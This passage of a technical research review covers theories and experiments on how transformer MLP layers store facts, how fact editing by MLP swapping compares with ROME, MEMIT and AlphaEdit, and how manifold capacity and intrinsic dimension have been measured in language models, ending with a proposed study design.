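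Setting the margin to zero gives the storage capacity. The number of parameters then has to grow in proportion to F log F, as in the counting bound. Garcia and colleagues call this storage optimal because of its rate of growth, not the actual number of parameters. The 10,000 facts carry about 133,000 bits, so the MLP with 720 units stores 0.12 bits per weight and the one with 180 units about 0.5. The value C = 1 is only an illustration, but measurements also show that the construction uses more parameters than necessary. Its best version, which solves equations for its weights instead of drawing them at random, still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. The construction of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many as this best version. With weights of limited precision, the total number of bits exceeds the counting bound by a further logarithmic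 factor.

### Four penalties for crowded embeddings

For keys and answers that are not random, Garcia and colleagues break the cross-talk into three factors. For each fact i, they put the similarities between its key and all other keys, K(kₜ, kᵢ), into a vector Kᵢ, and the overlaps (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ into a second vector, Vᵢⱼ. The cross-talk is the dot product of the two vectors, so it equals the length of Kᵢ times the length of Vᵢⱼ times the cosine of the angle between them. Each factor can be worse than it would be for random vectors, and the signal can be weaker.

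| Statistic | What it measures | Typical value for random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Key crowding, P_key | Greatest length of Kᵢ | √(F/m) |
| Value crowding, P_val | Greatest length of Vᵢⱼ | √(F/d) |
| Alignment, P_align | Greatest cosine between Kᵢ and Vᵢⱼ, ignoring its sign | √(log F/F) |
| Signal strength, S_sig | Smallest K(kᵢ, kᵢ) times smallest (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ | 1 − √(log F/d) |

Each statistic is the measured quantity divided by the value in the last column. The first three are penalties when they exceed 1, and signal strength is one when it falls below 1. Multiplying the first three entries of the last column gives √(F log F/(md)), the cross-talk term for random vectors. The number of parameters needed becomes proportional to

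F log F × (P_key × P_val × P_align / S_sig)²

If the keys crowd together twice as much, the MLP needs four times as many parameters.

The alignment penalty makes this formula pessimistic for some facts. It treats any large cosine as harmful, but cross-talk can also favour the right answer. For example, if towns with similar key vectors belong to the same country, cross-talk between them helps the MLP recall each town's country. The bound covers only separate facts, not general rules like this one.

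Garcia and colleagues tested the bound by pushing 128 random keys, their answers, or both towards a common direction. Its predictions tracked the smallest margin closely, with an R² of at least 0.95. They also took input and output vectors from the middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B and built new MLPs to map one to the other. The bound again fitted the margins for up to 128 pairs, and the number of parameters grew roughly as F log F for up to about 16,000 pairs. The pairs came from tokens in ordinary text, not from facts about the world. These results suggest that the theory can work for realistic vectors, but they don't show how Qwen's own MLP stores information.

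### Noisy queries

So far, the MLP has received each key exactly. In a transformer, attention must assemble the key from the prompt's tokens, and the result also includes small contributions from other tokens. Both groups studied this with sequences that contain one key token among meaningless ones. The model must give the key's answer at the end of the sequence.

Garcia and colleagues trained MLPs of different widths on 2,048 facts and put each one into a one-layer transformer. An MLP on its own answered every question correctly as soon as its smallest margin became positive. The full transformer still made mistakes until the margin was clearly above zero, because it gives the MLP approximate keys, which need a wider margin than exact ones.

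They define the attention noise ceiling as the greatest distance between a stored key and any query that attention produces for it:

ε = max over facts i and queries q for fact i of ‖q − kᵢ‖

The ceiling rose as they added more meaningless tokens to the sequence. In a separate test on MLPs alone, the margin fell in proportion to the size of the disturbance. Their theorem guarantees correct recall, for random embeddings, if ε is below about

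c₀ / (L√(F log F/d))

where c₀ is the margin for exact keys and L limits how steeply the MLP's output can change with its input. For a given margin and steepness, storing four times as many facts in the same number of dimensions cuts the tolerable noise by slightly more than half.

Dugan and colleagues had found a related trade-off with whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they spread equally in all directions. Whitening made their constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller when decodability was low. But the more strongly they whitened the embeddings of trained MLPs, the fewer of the stored facts a transformer could retrieve. The outputs of whitened MLPs changed more steeply with their inputs, and this steepness predicted how well a transformer could use them. They think steep MLPs make the surrounding transformer harder to train. According to the later theorem, steepness also amplifies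 noise in the query, so both effects may contribute to the poorer retrieval.

### Query clouds and manifold radius

The noise ceiling may be linked to manifold radius. This link is an inference from the two theories and does not appear in Garcia and colleagues' work or in the research on manifold capacity. Different prompts for the same fact give the MLP slightly different queries, so each fact has a cloud of queries, much as each class of images has a cloud of activations. The MLP has to give the same answer for every query in the cloud.

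The keys in these experiments have length 1, so a ceiling of 0.3 means that queries differ from their key by up to 30% of the key's length. Manifold radius uses the same relative scale. In both theories, larger clouds reduce capacity. In the fact-storage theory, a higher ceiling requires a larger margin, which reduces the number of facts that an MLP of a given size can store.

The ceiling differs from manifold radius, however. The ceiling is the greatest distance from the stored key, while manifold radius is an average over the points that a boundary would meet, measured from the cloud's own centre. If attention shifted every query for a fact by the same amount, the ceiling could be high even for a tiny cloud. The ceiling also has no counterpart to manifold dimension. The guarantee allows for noise in the worst direction, although noise along a direction that the MLP ignores would do no harm.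 Manifold capacity also concerns a flat boundary between two groups, while the MLP chooses among thousands of answers after a nonlinear step.

If the comparison is sound, models should fail first on facts whose prompts produce wide clouds, especially when the MLP is nearly full. This might explain some failures with unfamiliar names. For example, Pythia-12B gave a wrong answer about David Guetta when the prompt called him Jack Back, perhaps because the query for that alias lies too far from the stored key. To test this, researchers would need to record the MLP's input for many wordings of the same question and compare the size of the cloud with the margin.

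### Replacing a whole MLP

If an MLP stores all of a model's facts and the rest of the network only looks them up, replacing the MLP should change the facts and nothing else. Dugan and colleagues first tried this, and Garcia and colleagues repeated it with 16,384 facts about who wrote which book. They trained an MLP on the facts, froze its weights, and trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". To edit the facts, they trained a new MLP on the revised list and swapped it in without training the transformer further.

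The table shows the results of changing 10% of the authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three accuracies before it. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME and MEMIT, designed to confine its changes to directions that the other facts do not use.

| Method | New facts | New facts, reworded | Unchanged facts | Overall score | Perplexity on other tokens, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
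| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

AlphaEdit scored 0.924 when only 2% of the facts were changed, so much of the gap comes from the number of edits. ROME inserted most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT did the reverse. When Garcia and colleagues used a constructed MLP with twice the hidden width, the best of the other methods reached 0.847 with 10% of the facts changed. The extra width may have reduced interference between facts, but the two MLPs also stored facts differently.

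Swapping has an advantage in this comparison because the new MLP learned the complete list of facts, including those meant to stay the same, while the other methods have to patch an existing MLP. Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a pretrained language model's MLP layers, so swapping can't yet be used to edit such a model.

To make swapping the MLP possible, Garcia and colleagues also removed the transformer's residual connections around attention and the MLP, fixed some of the attention weights, and added a small separate component to handle ordinary language. These changes kept the transformer from storing facts outside the MLP. In their tests with meaningless tokens, models that only had to recall their training facts could store 2 to 8 times as many as models that also had to work with a newly inserted MLP, evidently because the attention weights were storing some of the facts.

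Even in this setting, a transformer cannot always use every fact its MLP stores. An MLP trained by gradient descent only to rank the right author first was 100% accurate by itself, but the transformer containing it was only about 90% accurate. Training the MLP to reproduce the author's whole vector solved the problem. All these experiments used one-layer transformers and facts whose key and answer were each a single token. In a large language model, a name may span several tokens, and many MLP layers contribute to the same residual stream.

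## Manifold geometry measured in language models

Researchers have measured class manifolds in language models since 2020, but mainly to study grammar, prompting and reasoning. Studies of memorisation in these models have used other geometric measures, several of which are also called "dimension".

### Words and parts of speech

Mamou, Le and colleagues were the first to apply manifold capacity theory to transformers, in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020). They studied BERT, three models derived from it (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and the original GPT. Each cloud contained 50 occurrences of one word, or of one category such as proper nouns, from different sentences. They used 80 frequent words, 33 parts of speech and other linguistic categories.

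BERT is trained to predict masked words, so Mamou and colleagues recorded its activations both with the word visible and with a mask in its place. At masked positions, capacity rose with depth while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell, much as in image networks. All four trends reversed when the word was visible. A visible word is easiest to identify from its input vector, and later layers make it harder to identify by adding context. At a masked position, BERT has only the context and infers the word gradually across layers.

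The weights were the same in both cases, so a cloud that shrinks with depth may simply reflect the answer the model is computing. The effect of depth also depended on the choice of words. Parts of speech became harder to separate in deeper layers for visible words in general, but easier, especially in the middle layers, for words that can be at least three parts of speech, where context has more to contribute.

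### How prompts change the clouds

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, studied what changes inside a model when a prompt gives it a classification task. They used another language model to write sentences labelled by sentiment, topic and intent, with five options for each. The test set had 500 sentences, so the cloud for each option contained 100 points. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and repeated them on Gemma 2 2B.

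They compared an instruction that listed the possible labels with prompts containing 1 to 40 worked examples. Worked examples made the clouds for the sentences' own tokens easier to separate in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12. The instruction had little effect there. At the last token, where the model predicts the label, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 on, and worked examples raised it further.

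With five or fewer examples, the model had higher capacity than with the instruction, meaning its clouds were easier to separate, but it was less accurate. With exactly five, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the choice of examples, while capacity at the last layer hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the information was well organised even in the low-accuracy runs, but that the model's output weights were poorly aligned with it. If facts behave in the same way, the model may answer wrongly even when its clouds for those facts are easy to separate.

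Their radius and dimension are simpler than the 2021 measures. Radius is the largest distance between any two points in a cloud, and dimension is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th principal direction. A cloud that varies equally in k directions has a ratio of k, while one with 90% of its variance in one direction and 10% in another has a ratio of 1.2. Unlike manifold dimension, this ratio does not depend on separating boundaries or the cloud's distance from the origin.

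The participation ratio also did not capture one of the main effects. When the examples in the prompt taught one task, capacity for the other two sets of labels fell in the final layers, even though the dimension of the clouds for those labels fell as well. Changes in the arrangement of the clouds' centres and axes outweighed the effect of the lower dimension.

### Separability while a model reasons

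In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity token by token as a model worked through a problem. In the main task, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations. It solved the operations in a fixed order and wrote down each result. Its final answer was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

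For each operation, Chun and colleagues split the expressions into two clouds by whether the operation's result was true or false. They measured capacity in the residual stream after the MLP, mainly at layer 20. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result and soon fell back close to the random baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation required the result. This second rise occurred even when the prompt prevented the model from repeating earlier results, so it does not merely reflect the words the model is about to write. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task about whether applicants met a set of criteria.

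A linear probe could still read a result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, so the information remained after capacity had fallen. The researchers suggest that the model moves a finished result out of the directions it is using for the current step. In support, they found that the direction separating true from false when the model solved an operation was mostly orthogonal to the direction separating them when it later used the result.

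A memorised fact may be easy to separate for only a few tokens, so a measurement at the wrong token could miss it. High capacity after the MLP may also be partly due to attention, since the more the model attended to an earlier operation, the higher that operation's capacity was at that moment (correlation 0.72 for directly needed operations).

Both the participation ratio and an estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed around 10 throughout. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a way of saving space in the residual stream. The rigid format may also have kept both values low, since at any step the 256 texts differed only in their operators and truth values.

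### Dimension during training

Other studies measure the cloud that all inputs form together, regardless of class. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked its effective rank in Pythia and OLMo models:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. Like the participation ratio, it equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions, but it gives more weight to small directions. The cloud with shares of 90% and 10% scores 1.4.

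After a brief collapse at the start of training, the effective rank grew two- to threefold and then fell. Memorisation, by which Li and colleagues mean how closely the model's probabilities follow the frequencies of word sequences in its training text, peaked towards the end of the growth. Almost 90% of the sequences used in this comparison were at most five tokens long, so a model could score highly without being able to recite any passage. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational. They reproduced the growth and decline in a small linear model in which some tokens were more common than others and there were more tokens than dimensions, so the pattern does not require a model to memorise particular passages.

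*Less is More* (2025) uses intrinsic dimension instead, and estimates it from each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance, which leads to

probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = x⁻ᵈ

The second-nearest neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the nearest for 44% of points in two dimensions, but for only 4% in eight dimensions. The study applies the estimate to small neighbourhoods of token vectors and averages the results.

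In a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise emotions, the average dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one epoch, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. The study also trained a small transformer on addition modulo 197. When trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible sums, the model memorised them without generalising, and the dimension rose and stayed high. In the runs that generalised, the dimension dropped as accuracy on new sums began to improve.

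These results link memorisation with higher dimension, whereas the 2021 experiments linked it with lower dimension. Both can be true because these results concern a mixture of all inputs, while the 2021 experiments concerned single classes. For example, if a network contracts each of 100 classes to a point but spreads the class centres out, as in neural collapse, each class has a dimension near zero while the centres together span 99 dimensions.

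The local estimate is also of little use for identifying which items a model has memorised. In the emotion experiment, it changed in the same way on the training, validation and test texts, although the model had trained only on the training texts.

### The intrinsic dimension of recited text

In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) asked whether a text's own geometry affects how easily a model memorises it. The study used 1,000 sequences of 150 tokens from the Pile and GPT-Neo models with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorised if it passed the usual extraction test. Arnold ran each sequence through BERT and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud of token vectors from the same neighbour distances. Part of a website's privacy policy had an estimated dimension of 2.08, and a travel description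 had one of 9.07.

The effect depended on how many exact copies of a sequence the training data contained:

- With fewer than 10 copies, models of every size memorised low-dimensional sequences more readily.
- With 10 to 99 copies, the effect was weaker in large models and slightly reversed in small ones.
- With 100 copies or more, dimension made almost no difference.

Arnold plots these trends but does not give effect sizes. Each plot divides the sequences into 25 groups by dimension, with at most 40 sequences per group, so small differences between neighbouring groups may be noise.

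Boilerplate could explain much of the effect. A privacy policy is easy to guess and probably has many near-copies online, but the study counted only exact copies. This would matter most for sequences with few exact copies, where the effect was strongest. A comparison with similar texts outside the training data, like the one Cooper and colleagues made for Wikipedia passages, would show how much of the effect is due to predictability.

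Arnold's result is worded like the 2021 finding by Stephenson and colleagues that manifold dimension shrinks, but the two studies measured different things. Arnold measured a property of the text itself. The vectors come from BERT, so a sequence would have the same score even if GPT-Neo had never seen it. Stephenson and colleagues measured how a trained network represents a whole class of inputs. Low-dimensional texts could be easier to memorise, and memorisation could lower manifold dimension, but either could be true without the other.

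The term can also refer to all of a layer's activations together. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of these activations in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families at only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. The table compares these meanings.

| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
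| Stephenson and colleagues | Images with the same assigned label | Manifold dimension | Fell in late layers after the network memorised random labels |
| Kirsanov and colleagues | Sentences in the same category | Participation ratio | Fell when the prompt included examples |
| Li and colleagues | Last-token vectors of many texts | Effective rank | Grew and then fell during pretraining |
| *Less is More* | Neighbouring token vectors from a whole dataset | Local intrinsic dimension | Rose during overfitting |
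| Mabrok | All activations at one layer | Intrinsic dimension | 1% to 3% of the available dimensions |
| Arnold | Tokens of a single text, in BERT | Intrinsic dimension | Lower in rarely copied texts that models memorised |

### Associative and geometric memory

Geometry may also be the way a model stores links between items. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways of storing the links of a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. Let Φ(u) be the vector for node u. As in the theory of fact-storing MLPs, an associative memory uses arbitrary, nearly perpendicular vectors and holds the links in a separate matrix W:

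score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all linked pairs (a, b)

In a geometric memory, the positions of the vectors hold the links:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

Suppose the graph consists of two chains, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3. An associative memory gives linked pairs a score of 1 and all others 0, so A1 scores 0 with both A3 and B3. A geometric memory could place A1 and A3 at (0.59, 0) and A2 at (0.84, 0), with the B nodes at the same distances along the other axis. A1 then scores 0.50 with A2, 0.35 with A3 and 0 with every B node. The geometric memory therefore encodes that A1 and A3 belong to the same chain, although the training data never linked them.

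To find out which kind of memory models use, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on star-shaped graphs, where many paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The models learned every link as a separate example, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to predict the first node after the centre from the node at the far end. The researchers then tested them on the remaining paths.

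A model that only looked up links would have to go back through up to ten of them without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers expected this to be extremely hard to learn, because training gave no feedback on those steps and did not reward a sequence of lookups that was almost right. Yet accuracy on the unseen paths was as high as 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Mamba, a sequence model that does not use attention, also succeeded. The vectors for the two ends of a path were closer together than vectors from different paths, so the model could find the first node with a single comparison.

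Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations for this preference and rejected them all. The path questions cannot be the cause, because the geometry also appeared in models trained only on single links. The models also had room for an associative memory. When the researchers froze the node vectors of small models, the same architectures learned all the links associatively. Associative storage was also quicker to learn, taking two training steps on a small graph compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement. Lastly, geometric storage is not much more compact. For graphs with about as many links as nodes, the associative version is at most twice as complex, measured either in bits or by the size of the weights.

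They have a partial explanation for a much simpler model made only of node vectors. Training on single links moved these vectors towards a few broad patterns in the graph, even with more dimensions than nodes and no penalty on large weights. But this model cannot store links associatively, so the explanation does not cover why a transformer, which can, would store them geometrically instead. The transformers' geometry was also less orderly than the simpler model's, which may mean that transformers combine both kinds of memory.

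Regularities in natural-language text can explain some geometric arrangements. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that the interval between two months alone determines how often they appear together. They prove that this symmetry leads word-embedding models to arrange the months in a circle. The star graphs have no comparable regularity, since nobody could infer a missing link from the others.

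It is unclear how much this applies to facts in large language models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that associative memory describes isolated facts well, and the geometry in their experiments was in the token embeddings, before any MLP layer. But related items can evidently form compact clouds without sharing a label, and any study of memorised facts would have to allow for that.

### Comparing memorised and unmemorised items at MLP outputs

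A limited search found no study that compares manifold radius and dimension at MLP outputs for memorised and unmemorised items in a pretrained transformer. Such a study could adapt the 2021 design to facts. Researchers could invent 2,500 people, randomly assign each one to one of 50 birthplaces, and continue training a pretrained model on texts about them. Each person would have one activation vector, recorded at the last token of their name, and the vectors of people who share a birthplace would form one cloud.

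Because the birthplaces are random, a compact cloud would mean the model had memorised them. With 50 points per cloud, the capacity floor would be 0.04, as in the 2021 study. If the names came from several languages, grouping the same people by the language of their names would serve the same purpose as the true labels.

The measurement should use the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, together with the MLP's input. If clouds grouped by birthplace are much easier to separate at the output than at the input, that layer has probably helped to look up the fact. If they are already separable at the input, earlier layers have done the work. The study would also need several controls:

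- People with random birthplaces that the model never saw in training, whose clouds should stay near the floor.
- A twin model trained on the same names without the birthplaces, to separate knowledge of the fact from familiarity with the name.
- The same prompt and the same number of points for every cloud, since both affect capacity.
- The absolute size of each cloud and its distance from the origin, to tell a cloud that has shrunk from one that has only moved outwards.

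To study a single fact in an existing model, researchers could word the same question in many ways and examine the resulting cloud of queries and the MLP's outputs for them. A small cloud would not be enough to show memorisation, because the model might treat all the wordings alike even when it does not know the answer. Researchers would therefore also need to try the same wordings on comparable facts that the model has not learned.

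For a passage, researchers could choose a single position in the continuation and vary the prompt, for example by starting it earlier or later, as long as the model still recites the text. The tokens just before that position should stay the same, or the cloud would mostly reflect changes in the local wording. Memorised and unmemorised passages would also need to match in length, number of near-copies and predictability. Researchers could estimate predictability with a model that had never seen the passages. Randomly assigning each passage to the training data of one of two models would be better still, because every passage would then be memorised by one model and new to the other.

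Even a clear difference in radius or dimension would show only a correlation with memorisation. Researchers could test whether the MLP layer causes the recall by replacing its output with the twin model's output for the same prompt, then checking whether the model can still name the birthplace or continue the passage.
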